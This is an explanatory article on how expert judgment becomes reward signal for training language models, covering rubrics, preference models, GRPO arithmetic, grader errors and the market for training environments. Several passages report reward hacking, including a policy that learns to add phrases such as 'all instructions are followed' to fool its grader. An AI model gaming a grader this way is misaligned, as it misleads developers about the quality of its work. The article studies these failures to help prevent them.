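# Turning expert judgment into training signal for AI models: environments, rubrics, rewards and what carries over

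## How expert judgment reaches a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one word piece (a token) at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of existing writing, which makes it fluent and fairly knowledgeable but not yet much use as an assistant. A later phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant that can answer a question, write a program or operate office software. Post-training draws heavily on human judgment. Developers pay people, increasingly professionals such as physicians, lawyers and programmers, to show or describe good work. The developers then turn this material into examples for the model to copy or scores it is trained to raise.

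Training on scores is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Writing about the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain distinguish environments from tasks. An environment is the set of actions the model can take, plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files, a database or a simulated website. A task is an instruction plus a grader, the ordinary program or language model that scores the attempt. They add that people use both words loosely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses similar terms in an engineering guide to testing, but calls one complete attempt at a task a "trial". Research papers mostly call it a "rollout"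 or "trajectory".

### A refund request, as an illustration

In this invented example, a company wants a model that can handle a shop's customer service. Its engineers build an environment, which is a simulated online shop with an order database, a page of refund rules and four tools. The tools let the model open an order, open the rules, issue a refund and send a message. The company then hires a woman who managed a refunds desk for ten years to write a task for this environment.

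Her instruction is to settle a complaint under the shop's rules. A customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked and wants a refund. The records she sets up show an order for a £38 kettle and a £15 set of mugs, paid for by bank card and delivered nine days ago. Under the rules, the shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days, to the card used for payment, and customers may keep anything worth less than £50.

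She also writes a rubric, a list of four criteria for a good result, with points attached to each. The table gives her criteria and the results of two attempts.

| Criterion | Points | What does the checking | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records show a refund of exactly £38 | 4 | Program, from the database | Met | Not met |
| The refund went to the card that paid | 2 | Program, from the database | Met | Met |
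| The model opened the rules before issuing money | 2 | Program, from the log of actions | Met | Not met |
| The message states the amount refunded and says the customer may keep the kettle | 2 | Language model, from the message | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | **10** | | **8** | **4** |

In attempt A, the model opens the order and the rules, refunds £38, and then asks the customer to post the kettle back, which the rules do not require. In attempt B, it opens the order and refunds all £53 without looking at the rules. It tells the customer about the £53 refund and says to keep the kettle, which happens to be right.

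The model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts like these at the same task. The algorithm then makes the actions in A more likely and those in B less likely. GRPO, a common method, does this by comparing each attempt's score with the average for its group. As Barber and Denain point out, if every attempt earns the same score, there is nothing to compare and the policy learns nothing from the task. The process then repeats on a few thousand more tasks.

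The manager's ten years of experience at the desk affect the policy only through an instruction, some records and four weighted sentences. If she values courtesy but forgot to write it down, nothing in the training encourages it. The policy can also earn two points for opening the rules without using anything in them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing what the task's author wanted.

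### Demonstrations and comparisons

Developers began using rubrics to collect judgment fairly late, after demonstrations, comparisons of two answers, labels on single steps, and automatic checks on the final result. All five are still in use.

For a demonstration, the refunds manager would settle the kettle complaint herself while software recorded her, and the developer would train the policy to reproduce the recording, a method called supervised fine-tuning. A recording captures things she would never think to write down, such as her tone. It leaves out her reasons and contains no wrong answers, so nothing shows the policy which details mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a model for mathematical and other reasoning, also argues that human examples limit how well a model that copies them can perform and keep it from finding approaches that no person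 would have taken.

People can judge some behaviour that they can't demonstrate. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person can recognise a good backflip but can't perform one with the robot's body, and would struggle to write a formula that rewards it. People also couldn't score everything the robot did, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to mark them consistently. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and then scored the robot in people's place. The backflip took 900 choices and less than an hour.

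The same experiments produced an early case of a learned reward going wrong. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

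Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, wrote demonstrations for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's answers to other prompts, four to nine at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under that reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

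The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so it could not tell from the data where contractors disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. They suspect, for instance, that InstructGPT hedged too much because the instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors were not specialists judging their own field, and OpenAI generally told them to skip anything they lacked the expertise to evaluate.

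The refunds manager would pick A from the two kettle attempts. Her choice doesn't record why, so it favors A's pointless request to post the kettle back as well as its correct refund.

### Labels on single steps

The next idea was to ask people where an answer goes wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers marked each line of a model's solutions to competition-style maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Candidates first marked 30 test questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

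Labelling each step is laborious, but it provides information that a final answer can't. When the answer is wrong, the labels show where the error is. They can also expose bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. On 500 problems held out of training, it chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent school and competition exams, the figure was 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model that had learned only from whether final answers were correct. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the gap cannot be credited to the type of feedback alone. A smaller experiment with identical data gave the same ordering, but its labels came from the large reward model instead of people. The team never trained the solution-writing model on these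 rewards, so their evidence covers only picking out good solutions, which is easier than learning to write them.

In the shop, the manager would approve B's opening of the order, mark the £53 refund as wrong and stop without judging the message. The method works here, but it assumes that work divides into steps that are each right or wrong on their own, which is often untrue outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers models that search documents before answering, includes an audit in which a frontier model checked another model's step labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for the reasoning in between. The reasoning figure rests on only a tenth of the audit, but the drop is large.

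DeepSeek tried step-level reward models and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how well-known research projects reached their decisions, lists the company's reasons. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. Using a model to judge steps led to reward hacking and extra retraining. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the more general point that a step-level reward model is itself a learned judge, so a policy can exploit it like any other.

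### Checks on the final result

Between 2024 and 2025, developers working on maths and code stopped using a learned reward model in much of their training. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct, and no reward otherwise. Others had already done this for mathematics alone, but *Tulu 3* applied it to several kinds of task within a general training programme.

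DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with rewards based on comparing final answers with known ones or running code against prepared tests, plus a component for correct formatting. The company did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. Without prior training on demonstrations of reasoning, R1-Zero improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

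Under this arrangement, the expert supplies a problem with a known answer, a set of tests, or the correct final state of the records before any attempt is made. The published work most similar to the kettle task is *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for measuring models. In it, a model serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, follows written rules, and can read or change a hidden database only through its tools. According to *Counsel* (2026), a program then compares the final database with a known goal state and checks whether the model gave the customer the required confirmations, such as a price. Each *τ-bench* task is designed so that the rules permit exactly one outcome.

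Real refund requests are usually harder to check, because several outcomes may be defensible and a check written for one of them fails the rest. Anthropic mentions an attempt that failed an evaluation as written even though the model had found a better solution for the user. Unit tests for code have the opposite problem of being too lenient. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the same tests, though some are plainly better engineered.

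A check on the result also gives the same score to every step that led to it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how every token of a correct answer can receive +1 and every token of an incorrect one −1. If the kettle task checked only the refund records, attempt A would earn full marks, even for the unnecessary parcel, and attempt B would be penalized for its sensible decision to open the order as well as for its overpayment.

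Much professional work has no answer key. R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, so for its successor DeepSeek brought back reward models for general requests. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons in which another DeepSeek model, not a person, had picked the better answer. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

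### Rubrics and expert-built environments

Rubrics are an attempt to set explicit standards for tasks that have no checkable answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace their rise to the success of checkable rewards, which made it more obvious that open-ended work had nothing comparable. They define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in ordinary language and divided into independent parts that different evaluators can check with the same result. Criteria may be graded dimensions, such as clarity on a scale, or yes-or-no statements like those in the kettle task. Another motive, according to Shan and Shao (2026) in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is that a developer can read a rubric, see which criterion an answer failed and change the weights, whereas a reward model gives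 a single number with no explanation.

Writing criteria takes experts a lot of work. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. Chen and colleagues say cost is the basic limitation of this approach and the reason researchers now try to have models write the criteria.

A rubric leaves out whatever the expert did not think of, and some of what she did think of gets lost in the wording. Shan and Shao stress that rubrics are written in natural language and so can be ambiguous. For example, the manager's fourth criterion requires a message that "states the amount refunded". Attempt B earned the points by stating £53, which was the amount refunded but the wrong amount to refund. The manager almost certainly meant something stricter. Yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, so a curt message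 and a gracious one earn the same two points. When a language model applies the criteria, it reintroduces the learned judge that verifiable rewards had removed, although this judge has written instructions.

The settings also changed in 2025 and 2026. Barber and Denain describe a move beyond maths and coding puzzles towards office work, such as updating customer records, filing expense reports and building pivot tables in a copy of a spreadsheet program. Such environments can combine several forms of judgment, as in the kettle task, where a program checks three criteria and a language model judges the fourth. Developers also use successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning, which is practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get. The demonstrations then come from a model, and an expert's criteria may be used only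 to select which ones to keep.

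## The arithmetic of turning judgments into rewards

A training algorithm needs either one number for each attempt or a set of attempts to copy. Developers use a few formulas to convert an expert's preference or checklist into one of these forms, and each formula keeps only part of what the expert expressed.

### Scores from comparisons

Developers usually convert pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has one hidden score, and that a higher score makes people more likely to choose the answer without making it certain:

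$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

P is the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2, r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores, and e is about 2.718. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, P is 50%. If r₁ is higher by 1, P is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, P is 95%.

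The reward model produces r, and its training minimises −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all the recorded choices. Suppose the refunds manager chose kettle attempt A, but the reward model scores A one point below B. The formula gives her choice a probability of 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. If the model had scored A one point above B, the penalty would be 0.31 and the correction much smaller. Christiano and colleagues used this formula for their clips of the simulated robot, but assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. Without that allowance, one careless choice between two clips with very different scores would carry a huge penalty.

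The single scale is a strong assumption. If half a panel of physicians prefers a cautious answer and the other half prefers a brief one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as if nobody could tell them apart.

### Scores from a rubric

For rubrics, the usual formula is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

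where x is the task, y is the attempt, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the attempt meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that a task with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a task with four. A checkable reward, such as a comparison with a known answer, is the same formula with a single criterion.

Rubrics often list faults as well, with negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, award points for avoiding them:

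$$r = \frac{\text{points for criteria met} + \text{points for faults avoided}}{\text{all points, ignoring minus signs}}$$

In another invented example, a tax adviser writes a rubric for a letter telling a client what he owes. The letter earns 5 points for the correct amount, 3 for the payment deadline and 1 for explaining how to pay. Quoting a tax rule that doesn't exist is worth minus 3. The total is therefore 12. The policy writes four letters.

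| Letter | Amount (5) | Deadline (3) | How to pay (1) | Invented rule (−3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | (6 + 3) / 12 = 0.75 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | (9 + 0) / 12 = 0.75 |
| C | Yes | No | No | No | (5 + 3) / 12 = 0.67 |
| D | No | Yes | No | Yes | (3 + 0) / 12 = 0.25 |

Other researchers subtract faults instead. The version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, divides the net points by the positive points alone and sets any result below 0 to 0. The letters would then score 0.67, 0.67, 0.56 and 0. For these four letters, the scores are the first formula's scores shifted and stretched, so a training method that uses only relative scores treats both sets identically. The choice of formula then matters only when the cut-off at 0 applies. A letter that explained how to pay, got everything else wrong and invented a rule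 would score 0.08 by the first formula and 0 by the second, the same as D.

A stricter approach gives a reward of 1 if the attempt meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so all four letters would get 0. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) contrasts this all-or-nothing score with the share of criteria met. Perfect attempts also quickly become rare as rubrics grow. If a policy meets each of eight criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all eight only 17% of the time. Grading errors compound in the same way, so a grader that is right about each criterion 95% of the time passes a perfect attempt only 66% of the time.

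All-or-nothing scoring nevertheless did better overall in the one direct comparison at Meta. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The untrained model satisfied every criterion on 51.4% of their test prompts. Training on the share of criteria met raised this to 53.6%, and the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 58.1%. The test itself used the all-or-nothing standard, which favours the matching reward. One third of the test involved instructions from earlier in a conversation, and there the share of criteria met did better, by 64.4% to 56.4%. A half-and-half mixture of the two rewards has a reported average of 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%, which would put it last of the three rewards.

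Developers can also leave the combining to a language model. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues, the grader reads the task, the attempt and the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives one mark from 1 to 10:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,\,y,\,\{d_1,\dots,d_k\})$$

Here f is the grading model and each d is a criterion with its label; the developers rescale the mark to between 0 and 1. Such a grader can mark letter B below letter A because an invented rule is worse than a missing deadline, even though the weights make them equal. But nobody can recompute its mark from the criteria, and a ten-value scale produces many ties. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall results with this kind of grader, and describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but brittle.

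### How GRPO uses the scores

GRPO converts every reward into an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{adv}_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s+\varepsilon}$$

Here m is the group's mean reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights, here written θ:

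$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{adv}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

G is the number of attempts in the group, and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability the policy gives attempt y_i on task x. The gradient, ∇_θ, is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely, and η sets the step size. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift the policy, and usually penalize drift from a fixed earlier copy of the model.

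The four letters have a mean reward of 0.604 and a standard deviation of 0.207. Their advantages are about 0.70 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.30 for C and −1.71 for D. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gives 0.61, 0.61, 0.26 and −1.48.)

GRPO therefore reinforces letters A and B equally, although one leaves out the deadline and the other cites a rule that doesn't exist. C earns a positive advantage despite missing two criteria, because the group's average is low. Only D provides evidence against inventing rules, and it also gets the amount wrong.

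Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences. If three letters scored 0.75 and the fourth 0.74, the advantages would be 0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth. That penalty is slightly larger than D's, even though the grader's choice of 0.74 over 0.75 could be arbitrary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, says that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this division out.

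### Breaking the tie between A and B

If the adviser thinks an invented rule is unforgivable, the simplest remedy is a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed fault cancels all credit from positive criteria. Applying that rule to the letters gives rewards of 0.67, 0, 0.56 and 0. B's advantage falls from 0.70 to −0.99, while A's rises to 1.17. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the veto to omissions. The reward is 0 if an attempt clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. If the amount were marked as essential, D's reward would drop to 0, but A and B would still have equal rewards.

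A veto deals with faults that someone thought to name. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more general problem with sums, where easy points can make up for hard ones. If a correct decision about an emergency and a reminder to drink water carry equal weight, the policy gains as much from the reminder, which takes no clinical reasoning. The paper proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only when the attempt meets every criterion in it. Suppose the policy meets the three criteria in a group 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, independently. Improving the hard one by ten percentage points raises the chance of completing the group by 8.1 points (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), while the same improvement to an easy one raises it by 0.9. A sum with equal weights would reward both improvements equally.

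The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using two scores. The first was based on the criteria written for each medical question, and the second on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Training on the ordinary sum raised the first score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the second from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the criteria and adding a clause to each group naming something that voids it gave scores of 35.0 and 36.8, which recovered only part of the loss in the second score. Having a model mark the original checklist as a whole recovered nearly 40% of that loss, slightly more than grouping the unchanged criteria did. A language model, not a clinician, judged both scores.

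Yet another approach takes the weights out of the calculation. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that examiners use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. They treat each criterion as a test question and each attempt as a candidate with an unknown quality z. The probability that attempt i meets criterion j is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

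where b_j is the criterion's difficulty, the quality at which an attempt has an even chance of meeting it. The discrimination, a_j, sets how sharply the criterion separates good attempts from bad ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the task and the criterion, and the developers keep adjusting it to the grader's latest verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best explains the attempt's whole pattern of verdicts:

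$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log P(\text{verdict}_{ij} \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term pulls the estimate towards 0, an average quality, and σ controls how strongly.

For the letters, let σ and every a equal 1. Suppose stating the amount and explaining how to pay are of average difficulty (b = 0), giving the deadline is hard (b = 1) and avoiding invented rules is easy (b = −1). Letter A then scores about 0.55 and letter B about 0.42. Both look better than average because they got the amount right, and A scores higher because failing something easy is stronger evidence against a good attempt than failing something hard. If inventing rules were a common mistake and omitting the deadline a rare one, so that the two difficulties swapped, the scores would swap too. The adviser's weights play no part in either result, so B would then come out ahead however serious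 she thinks inventing a rule is.

In the main experiment, with Qwen3.5-4B, the trained policy met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained by GRPO on weighted points, averaged over four datasets. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so ordinary variation between runs could account for much of these differences. The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of grading. When it checked only the most informative half of the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of GRPO with full grading.

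The model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, that each criterion is more likely to be met as quality rises, and that the verdicts are independent once quality is accounted for. The first assumption fits less well when a rubric asks for both brevity and completeness. Yazdani and colleagues tested the second assumption, independence, and found that the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the remaining dependence came from criteria with similar wording.

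### When every attempt scores the same

If all the attempts in a group get the same score, each reward minus the mean is 0, so the group provides no training signal, whether the attempts were all perfect or all bad.

Hard tasks therefore require a lot of compute. For a pass-or-fail task that the policy solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 2%, 16 attempts contain a success about 28% of the time, and 64 attempts about 73% of the time. Groups without a success use just as much compute but provide no training signal. Easy tasks have the same problem, since at a success rate of 98%, a group of 16 contains a failure only about 28% of the time. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every attempt has the same reward.

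A rare success has a large effect. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87, and each failure gets −0.26. This is useful if the success is genuine, but a bad attempt that the grader passed by mistake is reinforced just as strongly.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast a policy improves when each attempt is either correct or incorrect. With a perfect grader, the speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the policy's success rate, so progress at a 2% success rate is about 46 times slower than at 50%. At 0% there is no progress, because the policy never produces a correct attempt to reinforce. Developers therefore need tasks near the limit of what the policy can already do, or another way to give it a first success.

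Rubrics help by awarding partial credit, but less than their length suggests. A criterion that every attempt meets adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out when the advantages are computed. In the groups that Yazdani and colleagues examined, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every attempt, depending on the model and dataset.

### Copying the attempts that passed

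Developers can also use the scores as a filter, keeping only the attempts above a threshold for supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

D is the set of attempts that passed and |D| is their number. The token at position t is y_t, and y_{<t} is everything before it. The loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to each token of the attempts in D. The attempts may come from the policy itself or from a stronger model. (In on-policy distillation, by contrast, a stronger model scores each token of the policy's own attempts.)

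With a threshold of 0.7, filtering puts the adviser's letters A and B in the training set and discards C and D. The policy learns to copy B's invented rule as faithfully as its correct amount. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds C with the same weight as A and B. Filtering reduces each score to a yes or no, and the policy never learns from D what to avoid. Unlike GRPO, filtering can still use a group in which every attempt passed.

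Easy tasks can dominate the training data. Sixteen attempts at a task with a 90% success rate yield about 14 successful examples on average, while sixteen at a task with a 2% success rate yield 0.32. Unless developers limit the number of examples per task, the policy mostly trains on tasks it can already do.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares reinforcement learning with copying example answers released with a public set of rubrics. On HealthBench, the medical test, Qwen3-4B scored 35.1 after copying the answers and 31.9 after GRPO on summed criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions, copying lowered its score by 5.1 points and GRPO raised it by 3.6. The comparison doesn't vary how the example answers were chosen, so it can't show what the filtering contributed.

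### Random and systematic grading errors

All these calculations take the grader's verdicts as correct. Rad and colleagues work out what happens when they aren't, for tasks that an attempt either passes or fails. They call the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects δ_FN (false negatives), and the share of incorrect attempts that it passes δ_FP (false positives). If the errors are random, the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of incorrect ones by

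$$\frac{J}{s}, \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that tosses a coin has J = 0 and teaches nothing, and one with J below 0 trains the policy to fail. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct attempts and passes 20% of incorrect ones, so that J is 0.7. The theory, which assumes large groups, gives these averages:

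| Policy's success rate | Grader | Average advantage, correct attempts | Average advantage, incorrect attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Perfect | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | Random errors | 0.70 | −0.70 | 1.41 |
| 2% | Perfect | 7.00 | −0.14 | 7.14 |
| 2% | Random errors | 1.67 | −0.03 | 1.71 |

At a 50% success rate, the errors reduce the gap by about 30%. At 2%, they reduce it by three quarters, because 92% of the attempts that pass are wrong. The policy still moves in the right direction, since an incorrect attempt passes only one time in five, by luck, and the policy can't learn to repeat that luck.

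Experiments partly support this. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with artificial errors, and learning changed to unlearning at J = 0, as they had predicted. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), also on code, the best average test score in a run was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. Each setting was run with one random seed. The theory's implication that random errors only delay the policy's final performance is less certain. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of questions graded backwards, compared with 75.9% after training with correct grading. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% graded backwards, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Real training runs also have a fixed budget, so a delay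 can mean a worse model at the end.

A systematic error depends on something in the attempt, such as a phrase or a format, that the policy can learn to produce. Suppose the policy solves half its tasks, and 2% of its attempts include the sentence "I have checked every figure". The grader passes anything with that sentence and is otherwise perfect. At the start only 1% of its verdicts are wrong, a rate that would do hardly any harm if the errors were random. But attempts with the sentence always score 1, while the rest average 0.5, so the sentence has an average advantage of 0.98. A wrong answer that includes it gets the same reinforcement as a right answer. Once 90% of attempts include the sentence, 90% of wrong answers pass and J has fallen to 0.1, so being right adds little to the reward.

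He and colleagues had a very similar problem early in their work at Meta. Their policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader, so they added a criterion against such remarks. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test on arithmetic in which the grader wrongly passed answers with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. When the feature was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A feature that worked only half the time raised the policy's score too little to spread. The damage depended on how much the feature raised the score and how often the policy already produced it.

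Systematic rejections can be less harmful. If a grader rejects correct answers written as fractions, the policy can switch to decimals and lose only the use of fractions.

The theory takes δ_FN and δ_FP as given. A developer can measure them for a real rubric and grader only by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of experts, and the rates may change as the policy's answers change. The formulas also describe attempts at one task at a time. They can predict that a policy will state the deadline more often in this adviser's letters, but only tests on tasks left out of training can show whether it will also do so in a contract or an insurance claim.

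## What builders and buyers of environments report

Most environments that large developers train on are confidential, and so are the contracts for building them. The fullest public account of the trade comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published with Epoch AI in early 2026. They spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine more. All 18 worked for companies that sell environments, for leading AI developers or for newer, smaller developers (neolabs). Four other people checked whether the account was plausible but contributed no material to it.

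The article identifies the 18 people only by type of employer, so readers can't tell whether a founder quoted on prices was describing his own. Their answers are good evidence that a practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is. The sellers among them also have an incentive to describe demand as strong and their own checks as thorough.

### What developers buy, and for how much

One interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of demand, and a founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but do less for a model's other abilities. Coding tasks have become more like a programmer's job. They used to require a model to fix a fault so that certain tests passed, and may now also involve an issue tracker and a code editor. Several people expected the most growth in office work, which one founder said appeals to developers because it is valuable and measurable.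 A researcher at an AI developer complained that many of the copied websites built for such work are too buggy to be useful.

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from mid-2026, Brendan Foody describes how experts contribute to an office environment. Foody is chief executive of Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers and sells environments. In his example, lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real case and outline the files that such a case would produce, down to the emails and file sizes. Language models help fill in the contents, and engineers load the result into a copy of Google's office software. The lawyers then write questions, such as the maximum liability of an oil tanker company under a particular law, and a rubric for the answers.

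The best-known price for a copy of a website comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain repeat that figure, so it has only one source.

| Item | Reported price | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
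| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Several of their interviewees |
| One very complex software task | $20,000, rarely | One founder among them |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Foody |

Two founders separately said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. At that ratio, a builder needs four or five customers for a shared environment to earn as much as an exclusive one. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment companies, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers, so exclusivity probably pays better for most of them. Mercor is large enough to sell both kinds. Foody said the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers, mainly neolabs.

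Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, partly to push prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. They say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which at $20,000 each would come to several million dollars. That is far less than the $1 billion Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year, or the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

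Some of the sellers' figures don't fit together. Foody gave $2,000 as an example of a price per task and said that certain large developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At that price, one such developer would pay $100 million a month. Foody's host put Mercor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, which is less than two such developers would pay. Either most tasks cost far less than $2,000 or orders of that size are unusual.

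Buyers mostly want environments for reinforcement learning. An employee of one builder estimated that requests for training are 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Builders know less about how much their products are used for supervised fine-tuning, because customers don't always tell them. One founder said that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, since large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run and adding successful attempts to a fine-tuning dataset is easy. Developers also keep attempts from old runs and, according to Kourabi and Patel, use them to train later models. An environment that copies a website can therefore keep supplying examples long after the purchase.

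### How builders check a task

Builders first need to know how hard a task is for the model that will train on it, so they usually run the model on the task many times and count its successes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Foody's ideal task is one that the model solves once or twice in 16 attempts (6% to 12%). Buyers also want a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model never solves at first, since it may learn to solve them after training on easier ones.

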